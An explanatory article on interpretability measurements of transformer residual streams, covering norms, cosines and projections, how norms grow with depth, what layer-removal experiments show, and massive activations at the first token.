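# What norms, cosines and projections in the residual stream reveal about language-model behaviour

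## The residual stream and the numbers read from it

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and gives a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Nearly all current models are transformers, a design from 2017 that represents each piece of text as a list of numbers, called a vector, and revises that vector in dozens of steps. Anyone who has a model's weights can record the vectors at every step, and interpretability researchers use these recordings to work out how a model arrives at its answers. One vector may hold several thousand numbers, too many to read directly, so researchers often reduce it to a single figure: its length, how closely it lines up with another vector, or how far it extends along a direction that they associate with some behaviour, such as refusing a request. These figures take little computation but are easy to confuse, and two of them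 can rank the same pair of vectors in opposite order.

### From tokens to vectors and back

A model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A lookup table called the embedding holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary, so a prompt of 50 tokens becomes 50 vectors of the same width. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) use the name "residual stream" for the vector that starts as a token's embedding vector and is updated at each layer. They give its width as hundreds of coordinates in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

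Each layer of the transformer contains two blocks, and each block adds a vector to the stream. The attention block computes, for a given token, a set of weights over that token and the ones before it, mixes information from their vectors in those proportions and adds the result to the token's own vector. This is how information travels from one word to another. The MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) works on each token alone: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes the results through a non-linear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the outcome. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write a layer as two additions, which in simplified notation are:

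x (after attention) = x + Attn(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x (next layer) = x (after attention) + MLP(x (after attention))

At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything the blocks have added so far. The stream does no computation itself. What a block adds stays in the stream unless a later block cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this by adding the negative of what they read. The value of the stream at one layer and one token position is called an activation, and most measurements in this field start from one.

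After the last layer, the model uses the final activation to predict the next token. Every token in the vocabulary has a second vector, its unembedding vector u, and the token's score, or logit, is the dot product of u with the final activation. Guda (2026) stresses in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* that the activation influences the next token only through its alignment with these vectors. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. If one token's logit exceeds another's by 2, its probability is about 7.4 times as high. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

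Some recent models have several parallel residual-stream vectors per token instead of one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model series with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, describes learned weights that mix these vectors between layers. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a similar design with four vectors. Each block still takes in a single vector, a weighted mixture of the parallel ones, but researchers measuring a norm or cosine have to choose which vector to use. Peng, Rai and colleagues point out in *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not apply directly to these models.

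### Norm, cosine and projection

Let x be an activation with n coordinates x₁ to xₙ. Its norm is its length, by Pythagoras's theorem in n dimensions:

‖x‖ = √(x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²)

The dot product of x with another vector r multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results:

x·r = x₁r₁ + x₂r₂ + … + xₙrₙ

It grows when the two vectors point the same way, and also when either of them gets longer. Cosine similarity divides the lengths out:

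cos(x, r) = x·r / (‖x‖ ‖r‖)

The value is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. A projection divides out only one of the lengths. The researcher first scales r to length one, which gives the unit direction r̂ = r/‖r‖, and then takes the dot product x·r̂. Rearranging the formula for the cosine, with ‖r̂‖ equal to 1, gives

x·r̂ = ‖x‖ cos(x, r̂)

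so a projection is the norm times the cosine.

Suppose activation A has norm 100 and a cosine of 0.12 with some direction, while activation B has norm 200 and a cosine of 0.08 with the same direction. The projection of A is 100 × 0.12 = 12, and that of B is 200 × 0.08 = 16. B has the larger projection even though A is more aligned with the direction, because B's norm is twice as large. A paper that reports "stronger activation of the refusal direction" could mean a larger projection or a higher cosine.

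How often cosine and projection disagree depends on how much norms vary among the activations being compared. When the norms are nearly equal, the two measures give nearly the same ranking. Guda tested eighteen models of 7 to 120 billion parameters and found norms concentrated in a thin shell, so the activations differed mostly in direction. Comparisons become risky across layers, because norms tend to grow with depth, and across different kinds of token.

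Since the stream is a sum, its projection onto a direction is the sum of its parts' projections onto that direction. A researcher can therefore say that, for example, 5 of A's 12 units came from one attention block and 7 from everything else. Norms and cosines do not add up this way.

Rotating the whole coordinate system also leaves all three measures unchanged. This suits the residual stream, whose individual coordinates have no special meaning in theory, because one could rotate the stream and every matrix connected to it without changing the model's output. Training can nevertheless make some coordinates unusually large. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined reports of coordinates up to 20 times larger than any other and tentatively attributed them to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts its step size separately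 for each weight. The norm is computed from the sum of squared coordinates, so one coordinate 20 times the typical size contributes as much to that sum as 400 typical ones.

### What a block takes in

In most transformers a block does not receive the raw activation. A normalisation step first rescales it to a standard size, mainly to keep training stable. The older version, LayerNorm, has two parts. It subtracts the average of the coordinates from each of them, which, as *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) shows, removes the component of x along the vector whose coordinates are all equal. It then stretches or shrinks what is left to length √n. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction:

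RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ √n x/‖x‖

Here g is a list of learned gains, one for each coordinate, and ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. (LayerNorm has gains too, and usually adds a learned constant at the end.) As *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) states formally, multiplying x by any positive number leaves the result unchanged, so the result does not depend on the norm of x.

The block then takes dot products of this rescaled vector with its own weight vectors. If every gain equals 1, the dot product with a weight vector w is √n ‖w‖ cos(x, w). In a model with 4,096 coordinates, if w has length 1 and points along the direction in the example, the dot product is 64 × 0.12 = 7.68 for activation A and 64 × 0.08 = 5.12 for activation B. A produces the stronger response although B has the larger projection. This is the main argument for reporting cosines when studying what the next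 block will respond to.

RMSNorm places every activation on a sphere of radius √n, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) shows that unequal gains turn the sphere into an ellipsoid, so some coordinates count for more than others. The block therefore responds to the cosine between x and g ⊙ w, its weight vector reweighted by the gains. The cosine between a raw activation and a direction of interest is close to what the block picks up, but how close depends on that layer's gains.

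The cosine argument also depends on where the model normalises. *Transforming Rank* (2026) distinguishes normalising a block's input, its output, and the stream itself after the addition. The argument as given covers the first case. The open model OLMo 2 applies RMSNorm after its attention and MLP blocks (*LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog*, 2026), and in such a model the norm of the activation does reach the block.

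The norm of x affects the computation even though the block normalises its input. If the length of x doubles, the block returns the same output, but the model adds that output to a vector twice as long, so it changes the stream's direction less. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, compared the effects of norm and direction by moving activations a fixed distance, either by changing the norm and keeping the direction or by rotating the vector and keeping the norm. They worked mainly on Pythia-410M, a small research model in which norms ranged from about 15 to 25 at the layers they altered. Rotation raised the model's prediction error 42.9 times as much as changing the norm did at a distance of 1, but only 1.4 times as much at a distance of 20.

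In TinyLlama, which uses RMSNorm, the result reversed, and changes of norm did about five times more damage than rotations when the distance was small. This weakens what otherwise looks like strong evidence that direction matters more than norm. Vardhan and Teja suggest that the type of normalisation may explain the reversal. This is a guess, because the comparison included only one RMSNorm model. It is also a slightly odd guess, because RMSNorm discards the norm at each reading just as LayerNorm does, and differs only in not subtracting the mean.

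### The choices behind a reported number

A sentence such as "the projection onto the direction was 12" leaves out several decisions, any of which could have changed the figure.

A number read from the residual stream depends on the layer, on whether the activation is taken before or after the attention block adds its output, and on the token position. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) proposes a method for detecting harmful requests that uses the activation at the final token of the prompt, where attention can have gathered information from all the earlier tokens. The method measures angles rather than distances because norms grow with depth. Arditi and colleagues instead used all the tokens that a chat model's template inserts between the user's text and the reply. They computed a candidate direction for every combination of layer and position, then selected one by testing the candidates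 on separate prompts.

Other studies average over many tokens, and the result then depends on whether they divide by the norm before or after averaging. If A and B are two tokens in one reply, their mean cosine is 0.10 and their mean projection is 14. Dividing that mean projection by the mean norm of 150 gives 0.093 instead, because the longer vector gets more weight.

Centring means subtracting an average activation before measuring, and it can change a cosine completely. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions and have a cosine of −1. The raw cosine mostly reflects what the two vectors share with everything else in the sample. Centring removes that shared part, so the new cosine reflects how they differ.

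Finally, the projection depends on the scale of the direction. Researchers often compute a direction as a difference in means, taking the average activation over one set of prompts and subtracting the average over a contrasting set. Arditi and colleagues did this with 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. The length of the resulting vector is the distance between the two averages. If that length is 20 and the researcher forgets to divide by it, A's projection becomes 240 instead of 12, while the cosine stays the same.

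### Behaviour, probes and interventions

Researchers compare these numbers with a measure of what the model does. The simplest measure of refusal is phrase matching. Arditi and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained at least one phrase from a list of typical wordings, such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI". This method misses refusals in unusual words and wrongly counts replies that apologise and then comply. It also doesn't measure whether the text is coherent or harmful, so they added a second score from a judge model, Meta's Llama Guard 2, which labels each reply safe or unsafe. The two scores measure different things, so a reply of pure gibberish can count as safe without counting as a refusal.

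Accuracy on a set of questions is another common measure. Output probabilities are a finer one, since they can shift well before the wording of a reply does. Only 65 of 21,919 test prompts passed a basic knowledge check on Peng and colleagues' 781-million-parameter model, so they used a standard measure of divergence to compare whole probability distributions before and after a change. "Behaviour" in this literature may thus mean a refused request or a small change in the probability of the next word, and a result about one need not extend to the other.

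To connect activations with behaviour, researchers often train a linear probe. This is a classifier that multiplies each coordinate of an activation by a weight, adds up the results with a constant and compares the total with a threshold:

score = w·x + b

Training on labelled examples sets the probe's w and b. The score equals ‖w‖ times the projection of x onto the direction of w, plus b, so a probe is a projection whose direction and cut-off come from the data.

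Interventions change the activation while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of a direction, x + c r̂, and directional ablation removes the component along it, x − (x·r̂) r̂. Steering activation A with c = 10 raises its projection from 12 to 22, its norm from 100 to 101.7 and its cosine from 0.12 to about 0.22. Because all three measures change at once, an experimenter can't attribute the effect to one of them without further controls. Ablation reduces A's projection to zero and its norm to 99.3, and leaves the component at right angles to the direction unchanged.

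The arithmetic is exact only at the layer of the intervention. If a vector is added in layer 10, the resulting change in layer 30 is no longer just that vector, even though the stream is a running sum. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, an undated essay, explains that every block after layer 10 takes in the changed activation, responds to it non-linearly and adds something different from what it would have added otherwise. The essay concludes that the transformer's design does not guarantee that steering will work, and that such methods have to be judged on their results. That seems right, and it applies equally to using a mid-layer projection to predict the output.

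### Accompanying, predicting and altering a behaviour

The weakest link between a measure and a behaviour is a correlation. Vardhan and Teja, for instance, found that tokens deeper in a sentence's grammatical tree tended to have slightly larger norms (correlation 0.142, p < 10⁻⁴⁵). With enough tokens almost any correlation becomes statistically significant, and this one accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in norm.

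To test whether a measure predicts behaviour, the researcher fixes the layer, the direction and the threshold, then checks whether the measure correctly sorts examples not used to choose them. A measure can pass this test without playing any part in causing the behaviour. For example, a projection might predict refusals because it tracks words that often occur in harmful requests, while the refusal depends on something else.

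Only an intervention can show whether changing a measure changes the model's behaviour, and the result may differ from what a probe would suggest. Vardhan and Teja trained probes to identify a token's part of speech. The probes were 81.6 per cent accurate using only the activation's direction and 29.7 per cent accurate using only its norm, against 16.7 per cent for guessing. The researchers also moved activations a distance of 5, either by changing the norm or by rotating them, and tested whether the model preferred sentences whose verb agreed with the subject. Accuracy fell from 89.5 to 69.1 per cent when the norm changed, but only to 87.9 per cent after rotation. The contrast is only suggestive, because identifying parts of speech and judging agreement are different tasks, and the random rotations may have missed whatever the model uses. Still, it shows that the information a probe can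 extract from an activation is a poor guide to what the model's later layers depend on.

Peng and colleagues found the same gap in a model with four parallel streams. Streams 1 and 3 were similar by a standard similarity index. They set both streams to zero, restored one at a time and measured how much of the damage each repaired. On average across layers, stream 3 repaired 82 per cent and stream 1 67 per cent.

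## How the norm grows with depth and how much each layer changes the stream

The norm of the residual stream usually grows as layers add to it, in many models by a roughly constant percentage per layer. By the last layers it may be many times larger than at the start, so a vector that was large when an early layer wrote it becomes small relative to the stream. This growth also makes most layers appear to barely change the stream, and researchers have used that appearance to choose which layers to delete.

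### Growth in GPT2-XL

In GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, the norm of the residual stream grows with depth. In 2023, researchers ran dozens of prompts through the model and computed the norm of the activations at every layer. They excluded the first token from their averages because it can carry a massive activation (a coordinate hundreds or thousands of times the typical size) and its norm changes differently with depth. For the other tokens, the norm rose by a factor of about 1.045 per layer, most steadily between layers 5 and 41. At that rate, the norm would grow by a factor of 1.045⁴⁸, or about 8, over all 48 layers.

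*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives the simple case in which each layer adds a vector of length one that is unrelated to the others. The squared lengths add up, so the norm after L layers is about √L. The norm of such a stream would grow by a factor of 2.9 between layers 5 and 41, more slowly with each layer. GPT2-XL's norm grew by a factor of about 4.9 over the same layers, at a steady rate, so its later layers must add longer vectors than its earlier ones.

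The length these vectors need depends on their direction. If a layer writes exactly along the stream, a vector with 4.5 per cent of the stream's norm produces growth of 4.5 per cent. If it writes at right angles to the stream, Pythagoras's theorem gives the length needed for the same growth as √(1.045² − 1), or about 30 per cent, of the stream's norm. The blocks of GPT2-XL wrote shorter vectors than that, so part of what they added must have pointed along the stream.

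### Why later layers write longer vectors

Each block takes in a normalised vector, so a longer stream does not by itself lead to longer writes. Either the later layers have larger weights, or the content of the normalised vectors that reach them triggers stronger outputs. To test which, the researchers fed random vectors of a standard size to the MLP block of every layer. From layer 30 to layer 43, the outputs grew at the same rate as the blocks' real outputs, even though the inputs did not depend on the layer. The weight matrices of the attention blocks also grew at roughly the rate of those blocks' outputs. Both results suggest that larger weights explain the growth. The random vectors matched real behaviour only loosely, though, because they switched on about four times as many neurons as real activations did and produced much longer outputs.

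The researchers favoured the explanation that old content is easier to outweigh than to cancel. To delete a vector v from the stream, a later block has to add −v at the right length. Normalisation hides the stream's norm, so the block's input shows what share of the stream v makes up but not how long v is. Writing new content a few per cent larger doesn't require that length. The first token's behaviour is consistent with this explanation. It has no earlier tokens to draw on, so its norm is predictable, which should make cancelling easy. Its norm follows an irregular curve instead of growing steadily.

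Other evidence fits this explanation less well. In some of EleutherAI's open models, the norm shrank over part of the network. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the cosine between what each layer writes and the stream it writes to. In Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer model from Meta, the cosine was negative for much of the first half, so these layers partly erase what is already there. Layers can evidently cancel existing content, so the explanation can only be that cancelling is harder.

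Readers of the 2023 findings offered other explanations but did not test them. One was that larger writes in later layers keep information local, so each layer depends mostly on the few layers before it. Another was that a longer stream vector has room for more nearly perpendicular directions. This is doubtful, because how many fit depends on the vector's dimension, not its length. A third traced the growth to gradients, the signals that adjust a network's weights in training, which can grow or shrink exponentially from layer to layer. The researchers objected that models that normalise each block's input largely avoid that problem.

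Any explanation of the norm's growth with depth must also account for weight decay, a penalty on large weights that most training runs include and that should discourage such growth. Training recipes often exempt the gains of the normalisation step from this penalty, so the gains can still grow. *Learning in Compact Spaces* names them as the likely source of the large writes. Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, found that these gains grow with depth across 16 models from nine families, most clearly in the normalisation before the MLP block. In LLaMA-2 7B, about 99 per cent of the gain coordinates followed one shared and nearly steady upward path. Srivastava and Kanan interpret this path as a learned code for the layer's position. The measurement doesn't establish that, because gains would also rise steadily if later layers just had to write longer vectors.

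### Growth in newer models

The norm also grows with depth in recent open models, but the rate varies a good deal. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports factors per layer of 1.111 in GPT-2 small, 1.077 in Google's Gemma-2-2B and 1.326 in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base. Over the layers analysed, the norm grew by total factors of 4.3, 1.5 and 4.4, respectively. The Qwen3 rate cannot hold across a whole network, since 30 layers at that rate would multiply the norm nearly 5,000 times. The reported total corresponds to only about five layers of such growth. Csordás and colleagues also saw rapid growth in Llama 3.1 70B, where the stream's norm rose faster than the norms of the vectors that the blocks wrote. The factor of 1.045 therefore describes GPT2-XL, and researchers have to measure growth separately in other models.

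Some newer designs limit the norm's growth. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) describes Peri-LN, which slows the growth by normalising each block's output as well as its input. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), the team behind the Kimi models calls the shrinking share of each layer in a growing stream "dilution". To counter this, the team replaces the plain sum of layer outputs with a weighted mixture of earlier layers' outputs, with weights that the model computes by attention.

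Srivastava and Kanan dispute that growth is a defect. They trained models in which a formula ties the gains to depth, so that each block takes in a damped input and writes an amplified output. The stream's variance was between 4 and 100 times that of the standard design. They estimate that this version matched the loss (the average prediction error) of a standard 1.3-billion-parameter model with 3.4 times less computation. The two designs differed in more than the stream's size, so the comparison does not show that growth helps, but it is evidence against the view that a large norm must harm training.

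### How early writes fade

Suppose an early block writes a vector of norm 5 into a stream of norm 100, so the vector's norm is 5 per cent of the stream's. If the stream's norm then grows by 5 per cent per layer, it reaches 100 × 1.05³⁰, or about 432, after 30 layers. The early vector remains in the sum unchanged, but its norm is now only 5/432, or about 1.2 per cent, of the stream's. Since normalisation shrinks the whole stream to a standard size, a block at that depth receives the vector at less than a quarter of its original strength.

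Content that fades in this sense is not necessarily lost, because a later block can pick it up while it is still strong and write it again at a larger size. A rough test on GPT2-XL gives some idea of how far back the layers of a real model depend on earlier writes. Each block received only the outputs of the most recent blocks, up to a set limit. With the shortest limit, the model's loss was almost 9, and it fell towards the normal 3.14 as the limit rose, most steeply between 10 and 25. Recent writes mattered most, but those from more than ten steps back clearly mattered too. The shape of the curve is partly an artefact, because early blocks have few outputs before them and raising the limit beyond that number changes nothing for them.

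Because the norm grows with depth, comparing raw norms from different layers is not very informative. A norm of 300 may be small for layer 30, while a norm of 150 may be large for layer 5. Dividing by the layer's average norm corrects for this, and the size of a steering vector needs the same correction. The growth also affects projections. Activation A from the previous section had a cosine of 0.12 and a projection of 12. Twenty layers later, after growth of 5 per cent per layer, the same cosine gives a projection of 32. A researcher who measures 24 there could report that the projection has doubled, although the cosine has fallen to 0.09.

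### The angle between a layer's input and output

Norm growth also makes it harder to measure how much a single layer changes the stream. One can compare the activation that enters the layer with the one that leaves it, but the result depends on the measure. *Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models* (2024) explains that dot products are larger in deep layers, where the vectors are long, and Euclidean distances are smaller in early layers, where the vectors are short. Cosine similarity avoids both biases.

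Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, turned the cosine into a score called Block Influence:

BI = 1 − average of cos(x entering the layer, x leaving the layer)

The average runs over many tokens, and a score of 0 means that the layer leaves the direction of every activation unchanged. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, used the angle itself, measured at the last token of each text:

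d = (1/π) arccos(cos(x before, x after))

The angular distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 0.5 for vectors at right angles. It can be measured across one layer or several. If a layer adds a vector at right angles to the stream and this lengthens the stream by 4.5 per cent, the cosine between the layer's input and output is 1/1.045, or 0.957. That gives a Block Influence of 0.043 and an angular distance of 0.094.

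The cosine between a layer's input and output is usually high. *FoldGPT* (2024) reports values above 0.9 for most of the middle layers in versions of LLaMA-2, Gemma and TinyLlama, and takes them as a sign that these layers do little. Men and colleagues show that the architecture alone raises the cosine. In a freshly initialised model, each block writes a vector of roughly constant size while the stream's norm grows with the square root of depth, so each write changes the stream's direction less than the one before.

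The position of the normalisation step also affects which layers are most alike. *Mix-LN* (2024) found that the deep layers were the most alike in small models that normalise each block's input, while the early layers were the most alike in those that normalise the stream after each addition.

The cosine between a layer's input and output can be high even when the layer adds only a new direction to the stream. If every layer adds a vector of length one at right angles to all the earlier ones, the stream has norm √24 after 24 layers, and the cosine between the input and output of layer 25 is √(24/25), or about 0.98.

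*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) extends this reasoning to whole networks. It compares activations at every pair of layers, using a similarity index that runs from 0 to 1, and condenses the results into one number, which equals the number of layers if the activations at different layers are unrelated and 1 if they are all alike. When the writes of all L layers are unrelated to one another, the number is 2L/(L + 1), which is always below 2. The tested models with 7 billion parameters or more have 32 to 64 layers and scored between 1.15 and 2.30. These low scores don't show that a model uses only about two of its layers, because a model whose layers all did different work would also score below 2.

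Fifteen of the sixteen models, including the Qwen3.5 and OLMo-2 families, fell 20 to 44 per cent below that reference value. Gahtan and colleagues trace most of the gap to similarity between the vectors that different layers write. This similarity could come from wasteful repetition or from several layers building up one piece of content in steps, and the index does not distinguish between the two.

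### What happens when layers are removed

Deleting a layer tests its importance more directly. This is easy to do because the stream is a running sum, so it can pass straight from the layer before to the layer after. Men and colleagues ranked layers by Block Influence and removed those with the lowest scores, without retraining. They removed 9 of 32 layers from Llama 2 7B and 10 of 40 from Llama 2 13B, about a quarter of the parameters in each case. They then ran standard tests, including MMLU (exam questions with four answer options), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a text), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage) and XSum (writing a one-sentence summary of a news article).

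| Test | Llama 2 7B, complete | Llama 2 7B, 9 layers removed | Llama 2 13B, complete | Llama 2 13B, 10 layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45.4 | 44.0 | 55.0 | 54.7 |
| BoolQ | 71.6 | 74.7 | 82.4 | 62.5 |
| HellaSwag | 71.3 | 53.0 | 74.8 | 66.6 |
| XSum | 19.4 | 0.7 | 23.5 | 17.6 |

MMLU scores hardly changed, but the smaller model's summarisation scores collapsed. The same happened in Baichuan2-7B, a model trained mainly on Chinese, whose XSum score fell from 20.8 to 0.04. Men and colleagues suspect that errors accumulate when a model writes many tokens, whereas answering a multiple-choice question takes only one.

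Another of their results suggests that MMLU is insensitive to this kind of damage. They removed layers from a compressed version of Llama 2 7B and also measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between at each step. Removing 9 layers raised perplexity from 8 to 41, but the MMLU score was 43.4, compared with 43.2 for the complete model.

Gromov and colleagues removed a single stretch of consecutive layers, chosen for the smallest angular distance between its ends, then trained the model a little more on ordinary text to repair it. They tested models of 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. MMLU accuracy stayed nearly flat as the stretch grew, then dropped suddenly to the level of guessing. The drop came after removing 45 to 55 per cent of the layers in the Llama 2 family, 35 per cent in Mistral 7B, 25 per cent in Microsoft's Phi-2 and 20 per cent in the Qwen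 models. On HellaSwag and on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, Llama 2 70B got worse as soon as any layers were removed.

Having to write a long answer does not explain this difference, because Llama 2 70B's accuracy on MMLU still held up when it wrote out its reasoning before answering. Gromov and colleagues tentatively concluded that deep layers matter less for recalling knowledge than for more complicated computation.

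They also tried a rule that uses no activations and simply deletes the deepest layers except the last. It did badly before repair, but afterwards it performed almost as well as choosing layers by angle. Measuring angles therefore added little to knowing that deep layers are the easiest to remove. The last layer is an exception in both studies, and Men and colleagues found that removing only its MLP block did nearly as much damage as removing the whole layer.

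Removing layers does more harm to models that reason at length before answering. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) used Block Influence to choose which layers to remove from Qwen3-8B, which can write thousands of tokens of reasoning. Accuracy on MMLU declined slowly, but accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, was close to zero once 10 per cent of the layers were gone. They also varied the reasoning limit from 512 to 8,192 tokens. Qwen3-8B still benefited from a higher limit with one layer missing, but hardly did with two or three missing.

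Further training on up to 10,000 worked examples did not bring this ability back. A second model, s1.1-7B, had trouble after losing a single layer and often got stuck repeating itself, in one case with the same statement about divisibility by 17. So the 2024 results suggesting that a quarter of the layers were dispensable depended heavily on which tests the researchers chose.

### Whether models use their later layers

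Csordás and colleagues asked whether the later layers of a complete model build on the results of earlier ones or only refine an existing answer. Most of their measurements come from Llama 3.1 70B working on ten GSM8K problems. They first divided the norm of what each layer writes by the norm of the stream it writes to. This ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again in the last few layers. At about the depth of the drop, the cosine between the writes and the stream turned from negative to positive, so the layers went from partly erasing the stream to reinforcing it.

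They then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed the writes of all later layers. The change was large for layers in the first half of the model and small for layers in the second half. Skipping a layer in either half affected the final prediction about equally. The later layers therefore matter for the next token, but they work largely independently of one another.

In another version of the experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only for the earlier tokens of a text and looked at the effect on the tokens that followed. For most layers in the second half of the model, this made almost no difference. They conclude that these layers adjust the next-token probabilities and compute little that later tokens use.

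Models did not seem to use later layers more for harder problems. Csordás and colleagues computed a score that rises when later layers have more influence on future tokens. The score stayed flat as the problems in a mathematics test got harder and as questions needed more steps to answer. They used only 20 examples per level, so they could have missed a small effect.

They also trained linear maps to predict the activations of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the much smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers. This is weak evidence that the larger model computes nothing new, because a linear map can fit well and still miss a computation that occupies only a small part of the vector.

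Later work disagrees about the cause. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) argues that it is the growth of the norm, because a late layer would have to write a very long vector to turn the stream much, and weight decay discourages the weights that would produce one. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) trained models of the same width with different numbers of layers. The deeper models had higher final variance and less useful individual layers, but adding layers may change both without either causing the other.

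Training can change how much a model uses its later layers. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that models that start training with few layers and gain more along the way use their later layers more than models trained at full depth throughout. Weak use of depth is common among the models tested, but adding up layer outputs does not make it inevitable.

### When a small change decides the answer

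A layer that changes the stream only slightly can still have a large effect on the output, so ranking layers by Block Influence can underrate it. For example, if a stream with 4,096 coordinates has norm 100 and the last layer adds a vector of norm 5 at right angles to it, the cosine between the layer's input and output is 0.999, and its Block Influence is about 0.001. Normalisation then scales the stream to length 64, which leaves the added vector with a length of about 3.2. If that vector points along the difference between the unembedding vectors of "yes" and "no", and this difference has length 1, the layer moves the gap between the two logits by 3.2 and multiplies the odds of "yes" over "no" by about 24.

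In an earlier layer the effect can be larger still, because later blocks may amplify a small change. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, prove that a layer with an arbitrarily low score can be indispensable. For any set of labelled examples and any small number, one can construct a transformer that answers every example correctly, but gets every example wrong when its lowest-scoring layer, whose score equals that number, is removed. The construction relies on amplification and on other layers that make large changes in coordinates that don't affect the answer.

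Hinostroza and colleagues also removed layers one at a time from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo and measured accuracy on ten datasets, because a proof about a purpose-built network does not show how often this happens in trained ones. Removing layers that changed the stream more did tend to cause larger losses, but the correlation was moderate in Pythia (0.46 in absolute value), weak in Mistral (0.23) and very weak in OLMo (0.15). In OLMo, the size of the change therefore accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in accuracy loss. These figures leave out the first two and last two layers, which stand apart from the rest and clearly matter even without a score. Including them would probably have raised the correlations.

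The cosine score fails most clearly to reflect a layer's importance at layer 16 of OLMo. That layer's score is among the lowest, but removing it cut accuracy by 66 per cent on average and reduced the model to guessing on a set of science questions. Importance also varied with the task in ways that the score did not reflect. Removing layer 14 of OLMo reduced its accuracy by about 41 per cent on mathematical instructions and about 1 per cent on programming ones. In Mistral, removing layer 23 improved accuracy on the mathematical set by about 25 per cent and reduced it on the programming set by about 6 per cent.

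Hinostroza and colleagues ranked the layers of Llama 3 8B by how much accuracy on a task's training questions fell when each layer was removed, then deleted the least important ones. With 22 per cent of the layers gone, the model still scored over 75 per cent on HellaSwag, a test on which models pruned by cosine had got worse as soon as layers were removed. Some of the damage that Gromov and colleagues attributed to the needs of reasoning may therefore have come from deleting the wrong layers.

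A model's accuracy after layers are removed depends on more than how important those layers were. The layers after the gap receive activations unlike those in training, and can fail for that reason alone. In Gromov and colleagues' experiments, a little training on ordinary text after the removal recovered most of the lost next-token prediction performance. This suggests that the effect is large, because such brief training is unlikely to have replaced whatever the missing layers computed.

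## Unusually large norms, attention to the first token and the confidence of the output

Each block rescales the activation it takes in, so the norm of the residual stream usually matters only because the direction of a longer vector is harder for later layers to change. Researchers have found two cases where an unusually large norm has another effect. A few very large coordinates at the first token can cause many attention heads to attend to that token, whatever it is. In the last layer, certain neurons increase the norm of the final activation, which lowers the model's confidence in its next-token prediction. Both effects depend on normalisation, which shrinks the rest of a vector when one part of it grows.

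### Massive activations

Mingjie Sun, Xinlei Chen and colleagues named massive activations in 2024. They called a coordinate massive if its absolute value exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the layer's median, as McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos report in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026). Sun, Chen and colleagues found such values in fixed coordinates, mostly at the first token or at delimiters such as full stops, and the values hardly changed from one input to the next. They concluded that the values act as a constant bias on attention, since models with an explicit bias parameter did not develop them. Small models show the same pattern at lower values, so McClendon and colleagues drop the thresholds and track the largest coordinate.

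In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, a different group, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), followed massive activations through Llama and Qwen models from the first block to the last. They count attention and MLP blocks separately, so Llama 2 7B has 64. The massive activations first appear in the output of block 4, the MLP block of the second layer. They stay in the stream until block 62 cancels them by writing values of similar size and opposite sign. The blocks in between typically add a hundred to a thousand times less to the same coordinates. In Qwen3 8B, which has 72 blocks, the massive activations appear at block 14 and disappear at blocks 70 and 72.

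The late blocks therefore cancel content that an early block wrote. Massive activations may be easier to cancel than most content because their values are nearly the same for every prompt.

### How an early block produces them

The MLP blocks of Llama and Qwen use a design called SwiGLU. Such a block computes two lists of weighted sums from its normalised input h, passes one list through a smooth function called SiLU, multiplies the lists entry by entry and mixes the products with a final matrix:

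MLP(h) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h)

SiLU returns large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. Where it changes little, the block multiplies two linear functions of h, so its output grows with the square of the input. Sun and colleagues found that for the few coordinates that become massive, a single direction s accounts for most of this product:

output in coordinate k ≈ λₖ (s·h)²

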